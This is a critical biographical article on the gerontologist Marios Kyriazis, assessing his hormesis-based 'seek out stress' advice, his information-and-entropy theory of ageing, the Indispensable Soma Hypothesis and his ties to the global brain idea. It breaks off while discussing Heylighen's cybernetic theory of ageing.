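# Marios Kyriazis: from gerontology practice to the global brain and indefinite lifespans

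## Medical career and the case for mild stress

Marios Kyriazis (born 1956) is a Cypriot physician and gerontologist. He started in hospital medicine, wrote popular books about staying young, and later proposed that people could escape ageing by becoming useful parts of a technological network. His field is biogerontology, the study of the biology of ageing, but he is also trained in geriatrics, the medical care of old people.

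Kyriazis, who practised medicine in London, thinks that the body loses complexity as it ages and that new challenges can restore some of it. At first he had in mind ordinary challenges such as exercise, fasting, heat or giving a speech at a wedding. Later he came to count information as a challenge too, and digital technology as its most plentiful source. His account of ageing therefore had to cover networks, and eventually the AI in them.

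### Career

Kyriazis studied medicine in Italy, at Perugia and then Rome, where he took his degree in 1982. The profile *Dr Marios Kyriazis* on For the Ageless, an anti-ageing website whose articles he checks, places his training as a junior doctor in Cyprus, New York, Sheffield and Northampton. The biography in Kyriazis (2016), *Challenging Aging*, instead describes his time in America as "preclinical work" and places his acute medicine in Cyprus and the UK.

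He then studied gerontology full time at King's College London in 1990 and became a Chartered Biologist the same year, according to *User:Marios Kyriazis*, his own profile on OpenWetWare, a wiki for biologists. He also holds a diploma in geriatric medicine from the Royal College of Physicians of London. According to For the Ageless, he founded the British Longevity Society. The press described him as its medical director in 2005 and its president in 2009. He later set up the ELPIs Foundation for Indefinite Lifespans.

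He is now scientific director of the National Gerontology Centre in Larnaca. He holds the post in association with the health ministry, according to *Marios Kyriazis*, a page on the site of CLEA, the Brussels research centre where he is an affiliated researcher. The publisher Frontiers lists him as Specialty Chief Editor for geriatric medicine at the journal *Frontiers in Medicine* on its editor's page, also titled *Marios Kyriazis*.

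Most of this comes from Kyriazis himself. He has the byline on his own profile in the journal *Current Aging Science*, *Meet Our Editorial Board Member* (2016). The bookseller Abbey's carries a biography that matches the one in his 2016 book almost word for word, and Wikipedia once flagged its article on him as autobiographical. The dates mostly agree across the biographies, but this is weak confirmation because the biographies copy one another. He gave his total output as over 700 items on OpenWetWare and as over 1,000 in 2016, but both totals mix research papers with interviews, lectures and articles for the public. For the Ageless also lists a nomination for the Nobel Prize in medicine in 2017, which can't be checked yet because the Nobel committee keeps nominations secret for fifty years.

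His recent positions are better documented. In addition to the Frontiers page, Delphi Forum's *Marina Polycarpou*, a conference profile of another Cypriot gerontologist, lists a seat on the board of the National Gerontology Centre.

### The books

Kyriazis published four popular books between 2000 and 2003: *The Anti-Aging Plan* (2000), *The Age Defying Cookbook* (2001), *The Look Young Bible* (2002) and *Anti-Aging Medicines* (2003). As the titles suggest, these are self-help books, with advice on regimen, food, appearance and drugs. He returned to the genre with *The Peptide Bioregulator Revolution* (2018), about short chains of amino acids that their promoters recommend against ageing.

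The first of the two academic books, *Challenging Aging* (2016), opens with mild stress and stimulating surroundings, moves on to how cells might respond to information, and ends with life in a technological environment. Atanu Chatterjee of the Indian Institute of Technology wrote the chapter on energy and entropy. An appendix for the public contains a questionnaire on cognitive ageing and a set of practical challenges. Suresh Rattan, a biogerontologist at Aarhus University, stated flatly in the foreword that "Hormesis works," and he and Kyriazis later edited the second book, *The Science of Hormesis in Health and Longevity* (2019).

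In the 2016 book, Kyriazis also defines "indefinite lifespan", a term that recurs in everything he wrote afterwards. It means a lifespan in which the risk of death no longer rises with age. Ageing sets no limit on such a life, though accident, infection or starvation can still end it. In present populations, an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If it stayed at one in a thousand for life, half of all people would still be alive after about 690 years. Kyriazis reserves "infinite lifespan" for true immortality, which he does not promise.

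### Ageing as a loss of complexity

The theory behind his advice appears in *Practical applications of chaos theory to the modulation of human ageing*, a 2003 article in *Biogerontology*. Chaos theory deals with systems that follow fixed rules yet never settle into a repeating pattern, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The heartbeat is a rough example. In a healthy young person at rest, the gaps between beats vary all the time, over seconds and over hours, but in many old people they vary less. One measure physiologists use for this is approximate entropy, which is based on how often two similar runs of heartbeats continue with a similar next beat. If they nearly always do, the series is predictable and its entropy is low.

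Kyriazis extended the pattern to the whole body, arguing that ageing brings a loss of complexity at every level, from molecules to cells, tissues and the whole organism. He concluded that doctors should give drugs against the signs of ageing at irregular or pulsed intervals and at constantly changing strengths. He also concluded that people who want to avoid disability in old age should expose themselves to many different stimuli, with continually varied physical and mental exercise.

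Kyriazis knew that critics had found complexity increasing in some kinds of ageing and disease. He kept his interpretation because doctors could use it to measure age-related changes and monitor a treatment against them. Those clinical advantages make the hypothesis worth testing, but they are not evidence for it.

Even if an ageing body loses complex variation, irregular input from outside would not necessarily restore it. Irregularity is also different from healthy complexity. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of old age, makes the heartbeat highly irregular and raises the risk of stroke. Parathyroid hormone partly supports the advice about drugs, since a constantly high level thins bone while a daily injection builds it. But patients take the same dose once a day, so this evidence supports pulsed dosing but not irregular dosing.

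The 2003 article's use of complex adaptive systems also provided the framework for Kyriazis's later work. Such a system consists of many interacting agents whose joint behaviour changes as they respond to one another and to their surroundings. A body made of cells and a society made of people both fit this description, and Kyriazis eventually applied the same reasoning to both.

### Hormesis and its dose curve

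Kyriazis took his preference for variety from chaos theory. To explain why stimulation should lead to repair, he turned to hormesis, a response in which a low dose of a stress benefits an organism and a high dose harms it. Calabrese and Mattson (2017), in *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?*, describe it as an adaptive response to moderate challenges, after which the system works better or tolerates harsher challenges.

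A graph of benefit against dose is an upside-down U. (Plotting harm instead gives an ordinary U or a J.) The shape can be explained as the difference between repair and damage. The repair response rises quickly at low doses and then levels off, while the damage keeps growing. The organism benefits as long as repair exceeds damage, but past a certain dose it is harmed.

Exercise is the easiest example. Hard muscular work produces reactive oxygen molecules, which damage proteins and fats. Cells respond by making more antioxidant defences and increasing autophagy, in which they break down and recycle their worn parts. After a rest, the muscle can handle more exertion than before. People who never exert themselves miss these benefits, but training to exhaustion every day without rest causes injury faster than the body can repair it.

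This explains why a runner gets better at running, but the claim about ageing needs one more step. Kyriazis says that, "in crude terms", while the body repairs the small injury, it also repairs any age-related damage it finds. For that to be true, the repair response has to do more than the injury requires, and it has to reach the kinds of damage that make people old. Autophagy can clear faulty proteins, but nobody has shown that it can rebuild the elastic fibres of an old artery or replace lost heart muscle.

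The effect's limited size is another difficulty. In *Hormesis defines the limits of lifespan*, Calabrese, Osakabe and colleagues (2023), who firmly support hormesis, put the usual maximum response at 30 to 60 per cent above that of untreated controls. An effect with this limit might give people more healthy years, but it could not by itself keep the risk of death constant for centuries, so Kyriazis's larger goal would also need some other mechanism.

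### "Seek out stress"

These ideas reached the public in May 2005, when Kyriazis led an anti-ageing conference in London. *Stress your way to eternal youth!* (2005), a news-agency story based on a report in *The Telegraph*, summarised his argument that moderate stress makes the body produce more of the proteins that repair cells, including brain cells. This self-repair slows with age, he argued, so people should exercise it as they would a muscle. The suggested exercises included giving a best man's speech, following the manual of a new DVD recorder, helping at a youth club and redecorating a room over a weekend.

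In *Doctor claims stressed is best*, the satirical columnist of the trade magazine Personnel Today took credit for years of making his staff miserable. Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer lives, replied more seriously in *A Little Stress*. It agreed that effortful activity is good for people and classed it with exercise and eating less, as sensible but of small benefit. It wanted the attention to go to medicine that repairs the damage of ageing directly.

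Four years later Kyriazis's advice was bolder. "I advise people to seek out stress because it can make you live longer," he told the journalist Hilpern (2009), in *Worry more, live longer*. He added that the recession would be good for many people's health, even if they lost their jobs. This was the weakest form of his argument, because losing a job can lead to long-term unemployment, which Anna Phillips, a health psychologist at the University of Birmingham, listed in the same article among the chronic stresses that are bad for most of the body's systems. People who lose their jobs cannot tell whether the stress will be brief or last for years.

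A 2010 paper put the case for mild stress in scientific form. Its abstract, which the blog Fight Aging! reprinted in *Harnessing Hormesis*, proposes a long list of challenges, including fasting, heat and cold, mental stimulation and a more active sex life. It argues that because hormesis does not depend on the type of stressor and can occur in any biological model, new kinds of mild, repeated stimulation are "likely" to delay, prevent or reverse age-related changes. This conclusion goes well beyond the premise. Even if every stressor had a helpful dose for some outcome, that outcome might not be ageing, and the dose might be too small, or its range too narrow, to be useful.

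### The evidence in people

The evidence for mild stress is strongest in cell cultures and weaker for everyday challenges such as giving a best man's speech. *Hormetic modulation of aging and longevity by mild heat stress* (2006) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly warmed human skin cells as they aged in the laboratory. The treated cells maintained their stress proteins better and showed other signs of slower ageing. This is a hormetic effect in human cells, but skin cell cultures can't show how stress affects the heart or sleep.

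In people, the strongest evidence for mild stress comes from exercise. Its benefits are beyond dispute, but it is still unclear whether hormesis explains them. *Hormesis is applicable as a pro-healthy aging intervention in mammals* (2010), a review, reports only "some evidence" that diet, exercise and engaging activities work through hormesis. Kyriazis has become more cautious. In *The Impact of Hormesis, Neuronal Stress Response, and Reproduction, upon Clinical Aging* (2023), Kyriazis, Swas and Orlova acknowledge that several researchers consider hormesis controversial, and that its mechanisms and its role in ageing need more research.

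Kyriazis uses environmental enrichment to extend his argument from bodily to mental stress. Enrichment means surroundings with more physical, social and mental stimulation than usual, and most of the experiments use rodents. *Improvements to Healthspan Through Environmental Enrichment and Lifestyle Interventions* (Queen, Hassan and Cao, 2020) describes the standard set-up: a large cage with running wheels, mazes, toys and shelters that the keepers rearrange regularly. Such housing improves metabolism, learning and immunity, and it also works late in life. In *Implementation of environmental enrichment after middle age promotes healthy aging* (McMurphy, Huang and colleagues, 2018), mice that lived in it for twelve months from middle age ended up leaner, with better control of blood sugar, better movement and less anxiety.

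These results are solid, but they don't clearly support the case for mild stress. The enriched cages contain running wheels, so some of the benefit may come from exercise. The comparison animals live in bare cages, so the difference could come from relieving deprivation rather than from adding stimulation, and most people already live in richer surroundings than a bare cage. The enriched mice were also calmer, and if enrichment helps by lowering anxiety, that counts against the idea that they needed more stress.

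Studies of mental stress in people have had mixed results. Hilpern collected several that favour Kyriazis. In one, women who did a short bout of mental or physical activity before a flu vaccination produced more antibodies. Phillips and her colleague Doug Carroll had volunteers speak in public or do sums against the clock while someone harassed them. Those whose hearts reacted most were less likely to become obese or report depression, and more likely to report good health. Phillips cautioned that this did not prove cause. John MacLeod, an epidemiologist at Bristol University, followed 5,600 men in 27 Scottish workplaces and found less heart disease and fewer deaths among those who called their lives stressful. Stress may not explain the difference, because men in senior, well-paid jobs may complain of more stress and also live longer for unrelated reasons.

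Larger studies and studies of longer-lasting stress have found harm. According to The New York Sun's *The Ill Effects Of Stress*, the INTERHEART study of 24,767 people in 52 countries found that stress raised the risk of a heart attack 2.5 times. The researchers asked patients about their stress after the heart attack, so some may have remembered more of it because they were looking for an explanation. The same article describes a six-year study of chronically stressed caregivers. Their blood levels of interleukin-6, an immune signal linked to heart disease and diabetes, matched those of people 15 years older. UCSF (2006), in a report on its researcher Elissa Epel, also links chronic stress to a hormonal imbalance typical of old age. The evidence from telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, is less settled. Burke and Dunne (2022), in *How to remain youthful and resilient despite stress*,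 say that stress does seem to harm telomeres, but that nobody can yet be sure that psychological resilience techniques protect them.

Kyriazis has an answer to most of this second group of studies, because they examine long, heavy stress and he recommends short, mild stress. The answer is fair, but it leaves him with little direct evidence of his own, since none of the favourable studies shows that taking on more mental challenges makes people age more slowly. The link from mental effort to cellular repair was still an inference in the 2023 review, thirteen years after the 2010 paper. After listing physical stresses that increase autophagy, Kyriazis and colleagues write there that it "could well be" that cognitive stress does so too.

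### Why a safe dose is hard to fix

Advice to take a low dose of stress is only as useful as the means of measuring that dose. A doctor can specify a sauna's temperature and duration, but mental stress has no comparable unit, and the same speech can be routine for a barrister and an ordeal for someone shy.

In *Challenging Aging*, Kyriazis tries to solve the problem by defining stress as a disturbance that a system lacks the resources or time to adapt to, and challenge as one it can adapt to. Mild, positive stress counts as challenge. The distinction is sensible, but it classifies events by how they turn out, so someone deciding whether to take on a harder job can't use it to predict whether the job will do them good.

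The 2023 review suggests that people can judge a stimulus as they experience it: if it feels novel, hormesis is probably taking place, and if it feels boring, it probably isn't. This test is unreliable. The skin cells in the heat experiment benefited from repeated exposure to the same mild stress, and a runner can benefit from a familiar route, while a cancer diagnosis is novel without being beneficial. A person needs to know which side of the peak they are on, but novelty shows at best that a stimulus has registered.

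Feelings are also a poor measure of stress. Phillips told Hilpern that some of her volunteers found the timed sums very stressful but showed little bodily reaction, while others said they felt fairly relaxed even though their hearts were beating 20 times a minute faster. Hilpern's rules of thumb, that good stress brings a sense of accomplishment and starts to turn bad after 24 hours, also depend on self-reports.

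Age makes the problem worse, as Kyriazis's own theory implies. Following Rattan, he uses the term "homeodynamic space" for the range of conditions that a body can tolerate and recover from, and he holds that this space shrinks with age. If so, the range of helpful doses shrinks too, which leaves little room for error in the patients who could benefit most. The 2010 review of hormesis in mammals and people lists what a doctor would need to know before prescribing it: which stressors are safe, when to apply them, how age and illness alter the stress response, and how far genes and past experience determine who benefits and who is harmed.

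Even a brief shock can be dangerous for some people. In late January 1991, as Iraqi missiles fell on Tel Aviv, the city's main coronary unit treated almost twice its usual number of heart attacks. Carroll thought that in such cases stress might be the trigger rather than the underlying cause, in people who already had signs of heart disease. Kyriazis addresses his advice to older people, many of whom have those signs, some without knowing it.

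## Information, bodily repair and indefinite lifespans

Seeking out stress could at best give people a healthier old age, but from about 2010 Kyriazis wanted to remove ageing as a cause of death. He came to believe that medicine could never do this but that information could, if it was meaningful and people had to act on it.

### The ELPIs Foundation

Kyriazis founded the ELPIs Foundation for Indefinite Lifespans between 2010, when he worked out the hypothesis behind its name, and November 2013, when he described the foundation in *Defying Aging*, a Lifeboat Foundation blog post. ELPIs stands for "Extreme Lifespans through Perpetual-equalising Interventions", and *elpis* is also Greek for hope. He wanted to equalise the odds of living past 110 or 120, which are now very low because of ageing.

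The foundation recruited advisers from fields as far apart as neuroscience and transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. It also co-organised a symposium in Cyprus, "Pathways to Indefinite Lifespans", according to the Ronin Institute's page *Marios Kyriazis*. Kyriazis planned the second meeting for Larnaca in May 2014, a small event with some remote speakers and a live broadcast. Otherwise the foundation mainly served as a base for his theoretical papers.

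Kyriazis explained its approach by comparing ageing with polio. He argued that the sensible cure for polio is to get rid of the virus rather than keep repairing damaged nerve cells, and that researchers should likewise remove the evolutionary reason for ageing rather than endlessly repair its effects. But a vaccine can help the body destroy a virus, while the evolutionary reason for ageing is a history of natural selection, which nobody can remove from a living person. Researchers can change only the products of that history, such as genes and hormones, and to do so they must study how ageing works. Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues call why and how ageing happens "intertwined" questions, and they blame gaps in the science on studying them separately.

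### The case against rejuvenation biotechnology

Kyriazis criticised SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence) most, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey's programme to repair the damage of ageing at regular intervals. In *Is physical pleasure bad for your health?*, Kyriazis (2016) called waiting for others to invent anti-ageing treatments "hedonic" because it avoids effort.

His practical objections are more serious. In *A fanciful approach to curing ageing*, a Lifeboat Foundation post from November 2014, he describes a bone marrow transplant, which he takes as the model for stem cell therapy. The patient has up to 14 days of injections, then harvesting sessions of three to four hours on as many as five days, then sometimes three months in a germ-free room. An ageing patient would need several such treatments for different organs, all repeated for life.

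Doctors perform about 60,000 bone marrow transplants a year, while treating 1 per cent of humanity each year would mean treating 70 million people. Kyriazis says that if capacity grew by 20 per cent a year, it would take ten years to reach a million patients, and by then those patients would need treating again. He concludes that medicine could treat at most 0.015 per cent of humans, "ever".

The arithmetic does not support this. Growth of 20 per cent a year turns 60,000 transplants into about 370,000 after ten years, and into a million after between 15 and 16. The 0.015 per cent is roughly a million people out of seven billion, so it describes one moment in continuing growth. Repeat treatments would use capacity but wouldn't stop it from expanding. At the same growth rate, transplants would reach 70 million a year after about 39 years. Kyriazis assumed this rate himself and gave no reason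 for the growth to stop, though one can reasonably doubt that hospitals could expand more than a thousandfold.

The starting figure of 60,000 is also misleading. Most marrow transplant patients have leukaemia or another serious blood disease, so the figure reflects how many people need the operation more than how many operations hospitals could perform. The review *Management of multicellular senescence and oxidative stress* states that doctors have never used marrow transplants specifically against ageing and are unlikely to use them that way in their present form.

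Newer therapies may not need a transplant. *Targeting aged bone marrow for systemic rejuvenation* reports that young marrow has rejuvenating effects throughout the body in old mice, and suggests that future treatments could renew the marrow in place. Gene editing has moved faster. Kyriazis wrote in 2014 that the available way of delivering the gene-editing tool CRISPR was unusable in humans. By 2021 doctors had infused it into patients' veins to switch off a harmful gene in the liver, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for his own mutation. Cell reprogramming, which returns cells to a younger state, is further behind. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company Life Biosciences to test a partial form in people, by injection into the eye.

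These are treatments for particular diseases, which Kyriazis always accepted as a proper use of biotechnology. De Magalhães and Ocampo question how solid the science is behind the reprogramming companies. Lore, Poganik and colleagues (2025), in *Replacement as an aging intervention*, report a lack of treatments conclusively shown to slow human ageing. His scepticism about present therapies therefore still holds, but his claim to have shown that they can never work does not.

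De Grey replied to Kyriazis in the journal *Rejuvenation Research* in 2014, and Kyriazis dismissed the reply as "weak and mostly irrelevant". He gave critics a better answer a year later in *Translating laboratory anti-aging biotechnology into applied clinical practice* (2015), where he concedes that individual therapies might become easy to use but argues that their side effects would add up. If a patient needs twenty treatments, each with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 18 per cent. After ten rounds of all twenty, it is 87 per cent. If each treatment carried a risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance after ten rounds would be only 18 per cent. The objection is a good one, but its strength depends on how safe the treatments become, which he can't know in advance.

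His own alternative also has a problem of scale, because he thinks ageing will end only if hundreds of millions of people engage actively with technology.

### Information against entropy

The alternative appears in full in Kyriazis (2013), in *Reversal of informational entropy and the acquisition of germ-like immortality*. By information he means patterns that reduce uncertainty and help someone reach a goal. Trivial input does not count. The argument starts from four premises:

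1. Information, once organised, makes a system more complex. Complexity makes it work better, and a system that works better is more likely to survive.
2. Nature tends to move from the simple to the complex.
3. Ageing is a loss of information and complexity, or a rise in entropy. It happens because the body spends its resources on the germ line (the cells that produce eggs and sperm) at the expense of the soma (all the other cells).
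4. Reversing the loss must therefore improve survival, and taking in more information that requires action may reverse it.

Kyriazis explains the mechanism behind the fourth premise in terms of energy. Nerve cells use a lot of energy to process signals, and damaged cells process them badly. If meaningful information keeps arriving, the body has to supply energy both to process it and to repair the cells that do the processing. Resources are limited, so at some point the body takes them from the germ line. He expects this to happen as a phase transition, a sudden reorganisation like water turning to ice.

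The first two premises are too general. More complexity does not always help survival, as a tumour shows, and evolution often makes organisms simpler. Tapeworms have lost their guts, and many cave fish have lost their eyes. The third premise is unclear about what "entropy" means. In his 2003 work on chaos theory, Kyriazis said that the heartbeat becomes more predictable with age, which means that its entropy falls. Ten years later he said that entropy rises with age, citing among his evidence a study that used an entropy measure to show that old hearts lose complexity. Both could be true, since molecules can become more disordered while the heartbeat becomes more predictable. But then the two entropies are different quantities, and adding information to correct one need not correct the other.

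The argument depends on energy, and the amounts involved are small. An adult brain uses roughly 400 kilocalories a day, and hard thinking raises this by a few per cent at most. An extra 5 per cent would be 20 kilocalories, a little more than a teaspoon of sugar provides. A well-fed person can eat that much without diverting energy from the germ line. Kyriazis also cites work suggesting that a phase transition requires greater complexity, new challenges and a shortage of resources, but food is rarely short in rich countries. He cites an estimate that signalling takes 50 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy and that maintenance and repair take the rest, so if the total is fixed, more signalling leaves less for repair.

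Some of the paper's mathematics comes from other fields and does not fit. Kyriazis uses the formula mc² = BvLq to describe how light triggers a signal in the eye, but its left-hand side is the energy equivalent of a molecule's entire mass. For rhodopsin, the eye's light-sensitive protein, that is more than ten trillion times the energy of the photon that triggers it. He also borrows a model of gene networks in which fitness depends on the number of inputs to each gene, and treats those inputs as if they were information reaching a person, although information such as an email is not an input to a gene in the model's sense.

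### The equation

In an appendix Kyriazis proposes an equation for the activation of the brain:

Ai = (Σa + Σβ) / Δs − Δl

Here Σa is all the random stimulation of everyday life and Σβ is the stimulation a person seeks out. Δs is the total entropy of the system, and Δl accounts for the intelligence that individuals lose as global intelligence grows. When Ai equals a certain value, k, the brain is healthy and does not age. The brain is overstimulated when Ai is above k and understimulated when Ai is below k. An Ai of zero means the person is dead.

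He gives no units or measurements, so the numbers here are invented. Let k be 5 and Δl be 1. A person with 50 units of random stimulation, 10 of intentional stimulation and an entropy of 10 has an Ai of 60/10 − 1 = 5, which is ideal. The table shows what happens as entropy rises.

| Entropy (Δs) | Ai if stimulation stays at 60 | Total stimulation needed to keep Ai at 5 | Intentional part of that total |
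|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 | 3 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 120 | 70 |
| 30 | 1 | 180 | 130 |
| 60 | 0 | 360 | 310 |

To keep Ai at k, total stimulation has to equal (k + Δl) × Δs, so it has to grow in step with entropy, which Kyriazis says tends to infinity. The hours in a day are limited, so at some point the person can't get enough stimulation and Ai starts to fall. The equation therefore describes a delay of death, which is all that is claimed in the appendix, and not an indefinite lifespan. Under the equation, the oldest people also need the most stimulation, although his theory of mild stress implies that they tolerate the least.

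Kyriazis's description of death is also inconsistent with the equation. He describes death as infinite entropy and zero information, but substituting those values gives −Δl, which is zero only if Δl is zero. In the table, the person dies while still receiving 60 units of stimulation.

The equation's most important omission is repair. As written, stimulation offsets entropy but does not reduce it. If information helps the body repair itself, raising Σβ should lower Δs, or at least slow its rise. With that link in the equation, a steady amount of stimulation might also hold entropy steady.

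### Epigenetics as a faster route

Natural selection works over generations, through who has children and how many, so it can't change the body of someone who joins a social network at sixty. Kyriazis (2014), in *Information-sharing, adaptive epigenetics and human longevity*, therefore turned to epigenetics, the chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering their sequence. The environment can cause these changes within hours or days.

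In this version, information acts as a hormetic stimulus, a mild stress that changes gene activity in nerve cells and prompts them to adapt and repair themselves. His best example is BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells. Animals raised in enriched surroundings later carried more of the chemical marks that activate the BDNF gene. This shows that experience can cause a lasting change in how a gene is regulated in the brain, but not that the change slows ageing or diverts resources from the germ line.

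Kyriazis also argues that such changes can pass to children, and notes that the offspring of centenarians share some of their parents' epigenetic patterns. But they also share their parents' genes and often their way of life, which could explain the resemblance. He acknowledges the danger that the same kind of chemical mark that silences a harmful gene can silence a gene that suppresses tumours. In the 2014 paper he assumes that entropy in information theory, which measures how unpredictable a message is, behaves like entropy in physics. Without that assumption, reading something informative is no reason to expect less disorder in the reader's cells.

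### The disposable soma, reversed

Both papers rely on the disposable soma theory, which the British biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed in the 1970s. An animal has limited energy to divide between reproducing and maintaining its body, and in the wild something will probably kill it before long. If half of a population dies each year from cold, hunger or predators, fewer than one animal in a thousand is still alive after ten years. Genes for a body that could last fifty years would benefit almost none of these animals, while genes for having more young early in life would spread. Bodies therefore evolve to last through a likely lifetime in the wild, and they decay if they live longer.

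Kyriazis reversed the theory in a blog post in July 2015. If the body ages because repair goes to the germ line, then a body that became indispensable might get the repair back. He calls this the Indispensable Soma Hypothesis. In his formal statement, he proposes that people who are well integrated into an information-rich technological environment, and indispensable to its adaptability, may undergo "a reversal of their resource allocation priorities from the germline to the soma". The hypothesis assumes that systems keep useful agents for longer, which he later made into a law, and that the body does this by settling the conflict between germ line and soma in favour of the soma, especially the nerve cells.

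The reasoning has some support in Kirkwood's theory, which implies that safer surroundings should favour longer-lived bodies, since an animal that is likely to survive has more to gain from good repair. But the evolutionary benefit comes from the extra reproduction that a longer life allows. In the 2013 paper, Kyriazis defines fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce, then says that he has "drastically downgraded" reproduction. Yet natural selection cannot work without it. Someone whose body took resources from their eggs or sperm would tend to leave fewer descendants, and the trait would die out. Even in his own example, the menopause, one leading explanation is that older women who stop having children help their grandchildren to survive, so their genes still spread through reproduction.

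Kyriazis suggests that a neglected germ line would have the advantage of preventing overpopulation, because its damaged genetic material would be unsuitable for reproduction. But damaged eggs and sperm don't reliably prevent conception, and they can lead to miscarriages and to children with new mutations. In their 2023 review, Kyriazis and colleagues link falling birth rates in technological societies to the shift of resources away from the germ line. Contraception and the choice to have smaller families explain much of the fall without any change in how the body repairs its germ cells.

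### Evidence from worms, fish and mice

Kyriazis's favourite evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*. When researchers destroy the cells that would become its germ line, the worm lives much longer. Kyriazis suggests that the body may then get resources that would otherwise go to the germ cells.

Honor Hsin and Cynthia Kenyon had tested that explanation in 1999. They used a laser to remove the germ line from some worms and the whole gonad, including its non-reproductive tissue, from others. Both groups were sterile, so both should have had resources to spare. The worms without germ cells lived about 60 per cent longer, but those without a gonad had ordinary lifespans. Hsin and Kenyon concluded that the germ line sends a signal that shortens life and the rest of the gonad sends one that lengthens it. Removing the germ line did not lengthen life in worms that lacked *daf-16*, a gene that controls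 many of the worm's defences against stress.

This means that freeing resources is not enough to make a worm live longer, though there could still be a trade-off that the signals evolved to manage. Other work that Kyriazis cites also involves signals. In worms, DNA damage in the germ cells makes the rest of the body more resistant to stress, and stress in nerve cells can kill germ cells. The second finding is the closest to his hypothesis because it starts in the nervous system, but the stress was a build-up of misfolded proteins, which is very different from reading useful information online.

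In fish, the results differ by sex. Fight Aging!'s *The Germline Impacts Life Span* (2024) describes an experiment that halted the germ line at different stages in turquoise killifish, which live for only a few months. Females with no germ cells repaired damage better, while males with none lived longer. Fight Aging!'s *Germ Cells Influence the Pace of Aging Differently by Sex* describes a separate killifish study from Osaka, in which removing the germ cells lengthened males' lives but shortened females'. The better repair in the first study is some of the best support Kyriazis has, because it suggests that a vertebrate's germ line and soma do compete for resources. The shorter lives of the Osaka females count against a simple version of his theory, because eggs take more resources to produce than sperm, so females should have gained the most when those resources were freed.

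Mammals also tend to live longer when they don't breed. In 2025 Michael Garratt and colleagues published an analysis of zoo mammals and earlier studies of other vertebrates, and found longer lives after contraception or sterilisation. In males, castration lengthened life but vasectomy did not. This can't settle the question, since castration removes both the germ cells and most of the testosterone, while a vasectomised male goes on making sperm. Females on contraception are spared pregnancy and nursing, which use far more of the body's resources than repairing the DNA in their eggs. In all these studies, people blocked reproduction directly rather than through mental stimulation.

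The most relevant result on stimulation itself is a 2010 mouse study by Lorena Arranz and colleagues, which Kyriazis cites. Long-term enrichment that began in adulthood improved the animals' immune systems and lengthened their lives. This is evidence that surroundings can affect lifespan, although exercise may explain part of the effect, as in other enrichment experiments. The study provides no evidence about the germ line. If Kyriazis is right, the enrichment that lengthens the lives of mice should also worsen repair in their eggs and sperm. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of mice the same food and running wheels, adding mental challenges for only one group, and counting new mutations in the young of both.

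## The global brain and the usefulness of the individual

Under the Indispensable Soma Hypothesis, people age more slowly once they become indispensable to a technological environment. Kyriazis had already chosen the global brain as that environment. The global brain is the network of people and information technology, seen as one distributed information-processing system. He took the idea from systems theorists in Brussels and added his own claim that the network keeps its useful members alive for longer.

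### The idea in Brussels

The best-known proponent of the global brain is Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who works in cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves towards goals. He has directed the Global Brain Institute since it opened in 2012, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019), an editorial by the education scholar Michael Peters. Heylighen and his colleague Lenartowicz define the global brain as the self-organising network of everyone on the planet and the technology that connects them. They regard society as a superorganism, an organism made of organisms, and the internet as its nervous system.

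Heylighen's group models this network as a set of agents, both people and devices, joined by links of different weights. "Challenges", meaning problems, questions or opportunities, travel along the links. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the link that brought it gains weight, and later challenges are more likely to take the same route. Suppose someone asks a forum about a strange rash, and a nurse passes the question to a dermatologist who recognises it. Without anyone planning the route, the next question about a rash will reach the dermatologist sooner.

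In this model, the network strengthens or drops links. For example, a dermatologist who gives bad answers gets fewer questions but does not die younger as a result.

Peters likes the idea but thinks it is incomplete without an account of ownership. Undersea cables carry about 99 per cent of internet traffic, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon own a growing share of them. PESA Agora's editorial concludes that whoever owns the cables will govern the internet. Ownership matters even more for Kyriazis's version, because a network with owners may reward what is useful to them, such as attracting advertising, over what helps everyone else.

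In *The Global Brain and its role in Human Immortality* (February 2011), Kyriazis describes the global brain as the integration of all or most human brains through technology. He calls this a metasystem transition, a step in which separate systems become parts of a larger one, as single cells once became parts of animals. In his analogy, people correspond to neurons, and search engines and governments to specialised brain regions such as the visual cortex. He later guessed that the global brain might be fully working within 40 to 50 years.

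Kyriazis's formal link to Brussels is modest. The Ronin Institute's page *Marios Kyriazis* lists him as an affiliate researcher of Heylighen's Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group. That group is now part of CLEA, where he is still affiliated. Neither that page nor CLEA's, also titled *Marios Kyriazis*, mentions a post at the Global Brain Institute. He and one of the institute's researchers, Cadell Last, published separate papers in the 2014 volume of *Current Aging Science*. Kyriazis's was his paper on information and entropy. Last argued that humans, who already reproduce later and live longer than other primates, may eventually give up biological reproduction altogether.

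### Heylighen's own theory of ageing

Heylighen wrote about ageing too, and his paper cites both Kyriazis and Last. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, treats ageing as growing fragility: the body becomes less and less able to recover from disturbances such as infections and falls. He sums up what it needs in an inequality:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B

H measures variety in bits, so 3 bits cover eight equally likely possibilities and 4 bits cover sixteen. E stands for the variables that must stay within narrow limits, such as temperature and blood pressure. D stands for disturbances and A for the body's possible responses. H(A|D) is the uncertainty about which response fits a given disturbance, and B is the buffer of reserves that absorbs shocks passively.

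Suppose a body with no buffer faces sixteen equally likely disturbances and has eight responses. If it always knows which response to use, at least 4 − 3 + 0 = 1 bit of variation reaches the vital variables. If it picks responses at random, the minimum is 4 − 3 + 3 = 4 bits, the same as if it had no responses at all.

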